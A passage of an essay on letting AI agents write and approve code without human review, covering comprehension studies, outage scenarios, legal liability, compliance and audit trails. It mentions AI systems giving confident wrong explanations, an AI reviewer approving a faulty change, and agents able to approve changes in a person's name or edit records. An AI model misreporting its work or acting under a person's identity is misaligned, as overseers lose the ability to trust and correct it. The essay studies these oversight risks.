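He supports this with two cases. In one, a group set out to extend a compiler that another group had written. The second group had the full code, documentation and written design discussions, but several of its main proposals ignored features that the documentation discussed at length, and would have destroyed the simplicity of the design. The first group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help, and about ten years on, additions of many kinds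 had made the original structure useless.

The other case is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it for years diagnosed faults almost entirely from the annotated code and their own knowledge of the system. Other groups regularly got stuck even with the documentation and full guidance.

Two cases are too few to show that documents always fail, and the groups may have differed in skill. The cases also aren't evidence for reading diffs in particular. The people who wrote the compiler protected its design by reviewing proposals, and Naur thought newcomers had to work closely with people who already had the theory. A colleague who silently reads a diff and approves it probably learns little of that theory.

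The fourth step is also weaker against language models than it was against the software of 1985. A language model learns resemblances from examples, much as people learn faces, instead of working from a written list of rules. An agent that could change a program well, explain it and answer questions about it would pass Ryle's test.

But in each new session, an agent has to rebuild its understanding from the code and whatever notes it finds, as the group that extended the compiler had to. Current agents may be much better at this than that group was, but they still can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

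### The mental model of Claude Code

The Claude Code team takes the opposite position to Naur's. Wang says code review has two jobs, to find problems before release and to "build shared context and codebase understanding across the team". Yet according to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) quotes the team as adding that "we don't think anyone needs to". As claudenews understands it, developers are supposed to have Claude explain parts of the code as they need them.

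claudenews accepts that many teams get by with partial understanding, but points out that this is different from nobody needing a full one. The more serious objection is that Claude both writes the code and explains it, so the team needs a good way to notice when Claude is confidently wrong. claudenews found no such method in InfoQ's account, which includes a case where a model gave a neat answer that was wrong in a way that affected users.

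Asking the same model again is a weak check. In paddo's tests, models tended to repeat their own coding mistakes, and they may repeat a mistaken explanation just as consistently.

The Claude Code team might also be slow to notice that it was losing knowledge. Wang writes that the team tracks how many approvals and comments people give and how long changes wait for a person, and watches reverts and incidents for signs of harm. None of these measures how well people understand the code, so developers could forget a great deal before incidents rose.

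No one understood all of a large codebase before AI either, but it matters more whether each part has someone who understands it. Suppose each change at a four-person company is read by its author and one randomly chosen reviewer. If two of the four people leave, one change in six will have been read by no one who remains. Without reviewers, that share rises to half. If the authors don't read their agents' code either, no one has read any of the changes even before anyone leaves.

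This calculation assumes that reviewers read the code and remember it. At a company where they approve changes after ten seconds, dropping human review would reduce people's understanding of the code far less.

### What experiments have measured

In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 mostly junior engineers learned to use Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. That half averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the other half averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The difference was fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster.

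How people used the AI seemed to matter. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the engineers chose how to use it, so the more capable ones may simply have asked better questions.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand their own programs. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a website. Some used an agent that edited the code for them. The others used a chatbot that gave only general examples of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Students with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their code.

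Some of those questions matter little in practice. For example, a developer can look up which of two equivalent pieces of code was in the program. The agent's users were also worse at saying what a piece of code was for. They showed no clear disadvantage on questions about what would happen if someone changed the code, which are closer to a maintainer's work.

The students then added features without the agent. Those who had used it before did slightly better because they started with better code. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, these students did worse than the others. Good code can therefore make up for weaker understanding, at least in a small program.

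*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closest to testing repair. Thirty-five students, academics and developers each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chatbot. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted faults in the participants' own code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and had them look for the faults without help.

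| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Estimated time per fault found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds to the search for faults, but people also found fewer of the faults. One participant described the checking as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

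The gap may be smaller after a few months, as people forget the code they wrote. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in code they wrote alone by remembering the original, compared with 34% for code written with AI. On the other hand, the chatbot ran a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, which always got one of the tasks wrong at first in the researchers' trials. Fixing its mistakes may have taught participants more about the code than they would learn from a current agent that gets the task right.

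These experiments mostly measure what people lose when they stop writing code. None of them tested the effect of no longer reading it, which is what a company that drops human review wants to know. The nearest evidence comes from the students who used the agent. The seven who accepted its changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. But the seven also knew more about web development beforehand, and even they scored lower on average than the students who used the chatbot.

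### Cognitive debt

Many practitioners call this loss "cognitive debt" or "comprehension debt". Tavantzis and colleagues, quoted by Oertel and colleagues, define it as the gap between what a person or team understands about their software and what they need to understand to do their work. Both terms come from technical debt, Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for shipping immature code now and having to do extra work on it later.

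Researchers also use the term for other things, including the decline of a person's skills and a team's loss of shared understanding. The experiments have measured how well individuals understood small programs shortly after writing them. Practitioners report that the debt builds up unnoticed across a team over months and later makes repairs slow and expensive. Agarwal and colleagues include comprehension debt in their model of what practitioners believe, but nobody seems to have measured a whole team's debt over time.

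Skipping human review can still make sense. Suppose that skipping a review saves 20 minutes, but a person who later has to understand the change without help needs three extra hours because nobody read it. Skipping saves time overall if this happens with fewer than one change in nine, and for most routine changes it probably happens far less often. Skipping makes less sense for code that someone may have to repair during an outage, when three extra hours can cost much more than a developer's wages.

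### When the agent can't help, or is wrong

Suppose that at two in the morning the shop starts refunding some customers twice. Agents wrote the refund code, and nobody has read it. The developer on call would normally ask an agent to find the fault, but the AI provider is also down.

If the fault came from yesterday's release, she can revert the release without understanding the fault. If it has been there for months, as in the Microsoft 365 outage, she has to find it in unfamiliar code. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people without help took about 2.7 times as long per fault in code they had never seen as in code they had written. The pieces of code were short, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a search through a whole refund system would take.

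If the AI agent is unavailable when an engineer has to fix the refund code, she needs either a colleague who understands that code or a second AI provider. She needs one of these even if nobody ever understood the entire codebase. A second provider is cheap and would solve the problem unless the same failure had cut off both. The risk of an agent being unavailable is therefore a weak reason to have people read every change.

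A wrong explanation is more dangerous, because she may act on it and fix the wrong thing. Suppose the agent is available and tells her that the payment service is sending every request twice. She blocks duplicate requests, but the refunds continue, because the real cause is a nightly job that repeats any refund it classifies as failed. A colleague who knew about that job might have doubted the explanation immediately.

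She can test the explanation without knowing the whole system. If the agent is right, the payment service's records should show each request twice. Checking them is much easier than finding the cause herself, but she has to know the records exist and think to look. She could also ask a model from another company, but if the two disagree, she has to decide which is right. Explanations on demand are therefore most useful to people who already know enough to question them.

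The evidence on whether such explanations teach people anything is mixed. Engineers who asked conceptual questions did well in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, while nine who told it in technical terms what to write averaged 74%. Both comparisons involve few people, and people who ask for explanations may do so because they are confused.

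A design document could help in both versions of the outage. It might record that the nightly job repeats failed refunds, and why, which a diff of the refund code would not show. Engineers could read it when the agent is unavailable and use it to catch the agent's mistakes. It could also be out of date, like the internal wiki page that misled an Amazon engineer. Naur's compiler group had good documents but still missed what mattered in them.

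A company that has people read documents instead of diffs should check that someone learns from them. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, thinks developers still need to understand their agents' code but don't have to read it line by line. He suggests written explanations, quizzes, and small interactive models of the system that developers can experiment with. An advantage of a quiz over an approval is that someone who hasn't learned anything will probably fail it.

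Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, similarly suggests that companies may have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Review does look like an inefficient way to share knowledge. It teaches one colleague at a time, in whatever order changes arrive, and often leaves out the reasons for them. A team could probably learn more in less time from a weekly discussion of its most important design decisions, but it will learn less if it drops review without replacing it.

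People may also learn more when they expect to need the knowledge. Oertel and colleagues describe memory experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which relying on an external aid made people do worse on a surprise test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew a test was coming. A company could give its developers a test to expect by switching the agent off for an hour each month and having one of them repair a planted fault. This would also directly measure their ability to repair the software, which approvals and incident counts don't.

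### Who will judge the risky changes

Risk-based triage assigns routine changes to AI and dangerous ones to people. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* still calls for human experts to review security-sensitive code and trust boundaries, the places where software decides whom or what to trust. Today's experts learned by writing and reading a lot of ordinary code. If AI takes over both, it isn't obvious how anyone will learn to judge the difficult cases.

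Triage cut reviewers' average load at Vercel by more than half, so a new developer there would need more than twice as long to read the same number of changes. Reviewers may learn more from risky changes than from routine ones, but a beginner may not understand the risky ones well enough to learn from them.

Data on how AI affects skill over several years are scarce. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those who had qualified for ICPC or IOI, two major student contests. Perhaps the qualifiers used AI to add to their practice, while others used it instead of practising. But the study didn't assign anyone to use AI, so people who were already losing interest may have relied on it more.

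*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) uses a more pessimistic mathematical model, in which more AI assistance always leaves workers less skilled in the long run. This result depends on assuming that AI replaces effort one for one and that people gain skill only through effort. The model doesn't account for developers who use the time AI saves to study harder problems.

Companies may not see a shortage coming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption reveal much more about how well people use the skills they already have than about whether new people are gaining them. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already reducing learning on a large scale. But Meta and Anthropic had many engineers who learned to program before agents existed when they got their good results, so those results can't show how well the same arrangement will work with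 engineers who didn't.

A manager may also find it harder to tell who can judge other people's code, because a developer's own merged changes would no longer show whether she has that skill. In the study by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew little about web development produced games as accurate as the experts' when they used the agent, but they understood their code less well.

Models are improving so fast that AI may well become better than people at judging risky changes before today's experts retire. The shortage of experts would then matter much less. Anthropic expects that companies may need people for different things with the next model. But training an expert takes years, so a company that stops training them can't quickly replace them if AI doesn't improve in time.

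Past incidents are probably better training for reviewers than routine changes. The Claude Code team turns past incidents into tests for its AI reviewer, and a company could have junior developers review the changes that caused its own. They would see more serious faults in a month than ordinary review might show them in a year, and would find out immediately whether they had missed one. If each developer on the four-person team with 80 changes a week spent an hour a week on this, it would take four of the 27 hours the team could save by dropping human review.

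## Who answers for code that nobody read

The developer who repairs the refund code may have had nothing to do with the fault. Afterwards her company will ask who was responsible, which can mean who caused the fault, who has to explain it, who deserves blame or who has to pay, and these can all be different people.

### One leak and four kinds of responsibility

Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks an agent to build a page where customers can see their orders. The agent leaves out the code that checks who is asking. A second agent reviews the change, finds nothing wrong and approves it, because the shop's policy lets AI approve changes to customer pages. Months later, someone tries one order number after another and copies 20,000 names and addresses.

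This leak would not have happened without both agents, the engineer who asked for the page, the team that wrote the policy, the model's supplier and the thief. In that sense, they all caused it. Listing the causes helps the shop decide what to change, but doesn't settle who should answer for the leak.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them, and may face consequences. Here the forum might be the shop's management or a data-protection regulator. The engineer can explain what she asked for, and the policy team can explain why it left order pages to AI. An agent can also write an explanation, but nobody can discipline it, and its explanation may not give the real reason for its mistake.

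Blame depends on what people knew and could have done. The engineer deserves little blame if the shop told her to leave such changes to AI and gave her no time to read them, but much more if she described the change as a styling fix to avoid human review. The policy team is to blame if it knew that its AI reviewer often overlooked missing access checks, but less so if the reviewer had caught every similar fault in the shop's past incidents. A supplier that hid a known weakness in its model would also deserve blame.

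Perhaps nobody deserves much blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. The operator can't fully predict what a system will do, so it seems unfair to hold them responsible, and the machine can't bear responsibility either. For code review, the gap is narrower than it looks. A team whose AI reviewer misses two-thirds of defects can't predict which change will leak data, but it can predict that some faulty changes will merge. The team can be blamed if it accepts that risk for pages that show customers' addresses.

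Legal liability, the duty to pay compensation or a fine, depends on the country and doesn't always require blame. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the shop must protect its customers' data, and customers harmed by a breach of the rules can claim compensation from the shop. Employers usually pay for mistakes their staff make at work, so the engineer is unlikely to owe the customers anything, though she could lose her job.

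### Recovering the money from the supplier

The shop might try to pass the cost on to the company that supplied the model, but the supplier's contract will probably prevent this. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared the terms for nine AI coding tools and found that suppliers consistently gave users rights to the output and responsibility for its correctness. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid, whichever was greater. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against claims over its models' output, but not if they had disabled or ignored its safety features. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) found that every generative AI service it compared made users liable for output and accepted no liability itself.

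These terms can be hard to reconcile with the products they cover. Farrag and Saber report that Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating any suggestion the AI makes. But Cursor also sells a product that evaluates changes and approves those below a risk limit the customer sets. A customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it, so the two don't strictly contradict each other, but a customer who turns the product on may be responsible for an evaluation that no person carries out.

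GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such requirement in three documents that cover its volume customers. General law may still require those customers to check the output.

None of these contracts binds the customers whose addresses leaked. Their claim is against the shop, and the contracts affect only whether the shop can recover its losses. Software makers limit their liability similarly. Stanford Law School's commentary on StrongDM points out that companies use virtually the same disclaimers for code that no person has read as they did for code that dozens of engineers wrote and reviewed. It adds that insurers have no category for such software, which makes the risk hard to price.

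### "You land it, you own it"

Many teams try to settle the matter with a rule that whoever merges a change is responsible for it, even if an agent wrote it. Infosys' *AI as a Teammate* words it as "You merged it, you own it". GitHub similarly tells developers that they are responsible for code once they commit it.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found that four well-known practitioners all keep a person responsible for the outcome but expect different things of that person. Ronacher still reviews every line, and Hashimoto insists on a thorough manual review before release. Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, but good tests might provide that proof without anyone reading the code.

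Under this rule, everyone knows whom to call when a change breaks something, and nobody can excuse a fault by blaming the AI. A developer who expects that call also has a reason to check the change first, whereas two people who share responsibility may each assume that the other has checked. Kamalı and colleagues would have a person make the final decision to merge, partly so that every AI judgement can be traced to someone who authorised its use.

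But the rule can put the blame on someone who had little chance of preventing the fault. Farrag and Saber connect this risk to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, even if that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Whether the rule is fair depends largely on how many changes a developer has to answer for. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer opened 44 pull requests a month. Checking each for 20 minutes would take about 15 hours, roughly a tenth of her working time, so it seems reasonable to hold her responsible for them. If her agents land 20 changes a day, checking them at the same rate would take almost seven hours a day, and she could take responsibility for them all only by trusting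 that they work.

An engineer could land fewer changes so that she has time to review each one, but only if her manager lets her. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, accepts that engineers can own AI-written code they have carefully reviewed, but warns that pressure for speed turns the review into a formality. A manager who sets a target that leaves no time for checking should share the blame for the mistakes that get through.

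A company can also make people responsible for areas of the codebase instead of individual changes. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members explain that important parts of Claude Code have a code owner, who is directly responsible for their quality and must approve every change to them. This is fairer than holding someone responsible for whatever their agent produces, because the code owner can refuse a change and probably knows the code well.

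The natural person to answer for the product's outer layers, which only AI reviews, is whoever decided that AI review was enough. At the shop, the engineer would answer for what she asked the agent to build, and the policy team would answer for letting order pages merge without a human reviewer. Someone else might be better at repairing the page. Anthropic's Fiona Fung makes the related point that asking who made a change is no longer enough. The person asking may want to know what caused a failure, who can help a customer, or why the team made a decision, and these questions may lead to different people.

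### What auditors ask for

Some companies also have to satisfy an auditor. Phamous and two colleagues argue that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". One of those colleagues, Kacee Taylor, heads governance, risk and compliance at Vercel. This is largely true of the wording of three common frameworks, but two of them can still make it hard to remove people from code review.

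The **Sarbanes-Oxley Act**, a US law from 2002, covers the financial reporting of companies listed on US stock markets. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting every year, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine them. The section doesn't mention code review. Separation of duties comes from the control frameworks that companies use for the assessment, chiefly COSO, which calls for dividing incompatible duties between people or using another control where that isn't practical. For software that feeds into the accounts, this usually means that no one person can both write a change and put it into use.

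Two agents don't separate duties if one person controls both. An engineer who can instruct the author agent and also edit the AI reviewer's instructions could push through a change that hides missing money. The arrangement is easier to defend if someone else controls the reviewer's instructions and the approval policy, but an auditor may still want a person to approve. Meta avoids the question by keeping code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act out of RADAR. The law makes the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the company's reports and take responsibility for its system of controls, though not for each code change.

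**SOC 2** is a report in which an independent accountant assesses a service company's controls, often because its customers want one. Under the relevant criterion, CC8.1, the company should authorise, document, test and approve changes before implementing them, among other steps. The criterion doesn't require a second person to read the code, so Vercel's claim holds here. However, the accountant also tests whether the company follows the controls it has described. If the company has written that a colleague reviews every change, it has to revise that description before letting AI approve any changes.

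**PCI DSS**, the payment-card industry's security standard, is the most specific of the three. It requires companies to review their own software for vulnerabilities before release, but a note quoted by WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard, allows manual reviews, automated ones or both. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, someone other than the author must do the review and management must approve the result, but only if the company reviews manually.

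The second-person rule therefore applies to a company that relies on human reviewers but not to one that uses only automated review. Earlier versions of the standard did not make this distinction. Stanford University IT's *15 custom application code change reviews policy*, which appears to follow an older version, lists review by another individual and approval by management while also allowing automatic review. A company with a similar policy may have committed to more than the current standard requires.

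Some approval requirements still apply when review is automated. *pci dss v4.0 glossary of terms abbreviations and acronyms* (2025) defines change control as reviewing, testing and approving changes before implementation, and the standard requires authorised parties to give that approval. The shop would have to persuade its assessor that an AI counts as an authorised party, or that a person who approved the policy in advance had authorised every change under it. Vercel's system doesn't test the hardest case, because it still sends payment and login changes to people.

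Anthropic's guide to AI review sets stricter conditions than Vercel does. It says that separation of duties holds only if GitHub requires a person's approval. It also recommends cancelling approvals when new code arrives and turning off the option to bypass the rules. Agents must also not have access to the owners' login credentials, or an agent could approve a change in a person's name.

Farrag and Saber examined 15 controls that can force a check on agents' work. According to the vendors' documentation, 13 of these are controls that customers can turn on or off, or may be allowed to bypass. An auditor therefore has to check how the controls are set, not just whether the product offers them.

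### New duties for software makers in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer harm must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Human review therefore affects liability to the extent that it prevents defects. A maker is liable for harm caused by a defect even if two engineers read every line, and skipping human review doesn't by itself make the maker liable.

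The directive covers injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. If a faulty update wiped Ana's family photos, she could claim under it. She could not claim for the leak of her address alone, because the preamble excludes privacy violations by themselves. For that, she would have to rely on data-protection law. A contract can't take away an injured person's rights under the directive, so a software company's usual disclaimers have no effect on such claims.

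A maker with poor records can also lose its case. A court can order it to disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller report within 72 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to assess security risks, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones during a support period. They will also have to carry out "effective and regular tests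 and reviews" of security, but the act doesn't require a person to do the reviewing.

The act would probably cover the shop's mobile app but not an ordinary website. If attackers exploited a fault in the app, the shop would have three days to describe the problem and what it was doing about it. That could be hard if nobody understood the code and the agent's explanation was wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Farrag and Saber note that it does not classify coding agents as high-risk. EU law therefore lets a company merge unread code, but makes it pay for certain kinds of harm and manage the security risks.

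### Open-source projects

The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteer projects still need to know who will take responsibility for a change, because a stranger can submit one and disappear.

The Linux kernel project has long required contributors to add a "Signed-off-by" line certifying that they have the right to submit the code. Its policy on AI coding assistants forbids agents to add this line. The person submitting the change must review all the AI-generated code, take full responsibility for it and add their own sign-off, and should name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line. Submitting AI-generated code without reading it therefore breaks the rules, but the maintainers who decide what to merge can't see whether the contributor read it.

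*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes similar rules elsewhere. CloudNativePG, a database project, never accepts "The AI generated it" as an answer to a reviewer's question. The Jaeger project, which develops a monitoring tool, tells contributors that they own everything they submit. The paper interprets accountability in these projects as having to answer for a change, not as taking the blame. It also notes that these rules make it harder for people to take part if they can't explain a change or promise to maintain it.

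Such policies are still uncommon. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

The paper's survey of 239 practitioners, many of them from open-source projects, shows why maintainers want these rules. Almost 78% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI changes from newcomers a major problem. One respondent complained that a change might save its author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour.

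Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer has to do because the contributor hasn't explained the change, tested it properly or agreed to look after it. Before starting a review, 42% of respondents wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. If a change was described as reorganising code without altering its behaviour and had passed CI, 52% would probably accept it without further explanation if it came from a person, but only 20% if it came from an AI. The real difference may be smaller, partly because the question about AI changes put more emphasis on the need for an explanation.

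Most respondents didn't want to shut AI users out. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output with little effort, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, and 13% would close changes that looked like unedited AI output. These are stated intentions, and a maintainer with hundreds of submissions waiting may be less patient.

In open source, the ownership rule mainly protects the reviewer's time. A volunteer project can refuse to merge a change from a contributor who ignores the rule, but it can't make anyone come back a year later to fix code it has merged.

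### Reconstructing an approval

After the leak, an investigator at the shop would want to know why the code for an order page was merged without a check on who was requesting the page. GitHub might not have kept the answer. Farrag and Saber report that, according to GitHub's documentation, its audit log keeps a record of a submitted review for 180 days. The fields they found listed for that record don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or what the reviewer checked. The pull request normally still shows the approval, but not what anyone examined.

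The name on a review record can also mislead. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code posts replies in review discussions under the user's GitHub account, with only a label in the text to show that an AI wrote them. Tools such as Sigstore can prove that a particular account carried out a step in building the software, but not that a person read the code.

Other agents may leave even less evidence. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) scored different types of AI agents on how auditable they are. Coding agents scored highest but averaged only 34.6 out of 100, and the paper concludes that many agents record too little for anyone to reconstruct incidents reliably.

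For the leak, the investigator would need at least the following:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| What did the engineer want? | Her request and any later instructions |
| Why did no person have to approve? | The policy in force that day, the risk label, and who last changed the policy |
| What did the AI reviewer examine? | The exact code, the reviewer's instructions, the other files it read, and the model's version |
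| Did anything raise a warning? | All findings and test results, including those someone dismissed |
| How many attempts did it take? | Every earlier version and verdict |

It is easy to forget to record the review policy that applied when the change was made. If the shop has since moved order pages into the high-risk group, an investigator who sees only today's rules will wonder why nobody followed them. The number of review attempts could show that a faulty change passed by luck after several rejections.

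Vercel already keeps part of this record. It saves its classifier's evidence and reasoning with each label, at a cost of about five cents per change. If the shop's classifier had written "adds a page layout, no risk found", the investigator would learn that its stated reasons didn't mention access to customer data, though those may not be the real reasons. The shop would also need the AI reviewer's findings, since the classifier only assesses risk.

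Rahman and colleagues propose a "stewardship trace" for the human side, which would record which parts an agent generated, which parts a person revised, how they tested the result, what remained uncertain and who would maintain the code. For an unread change, the entry for human revision should be "none". That is more useful than an approval from someone who never opened the file, because an investigator can then go straight to the people who decided that nobody needed to read the code.

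The shop should keep these records where its agents can't edit them, after removing any passwords and customer data that could leak. It can test the records before anything goes wrong by picking an unread change that merged seven months ago, past GitHub's 180-day limit, and asking someone who wasn't involved to find out why it was approved.
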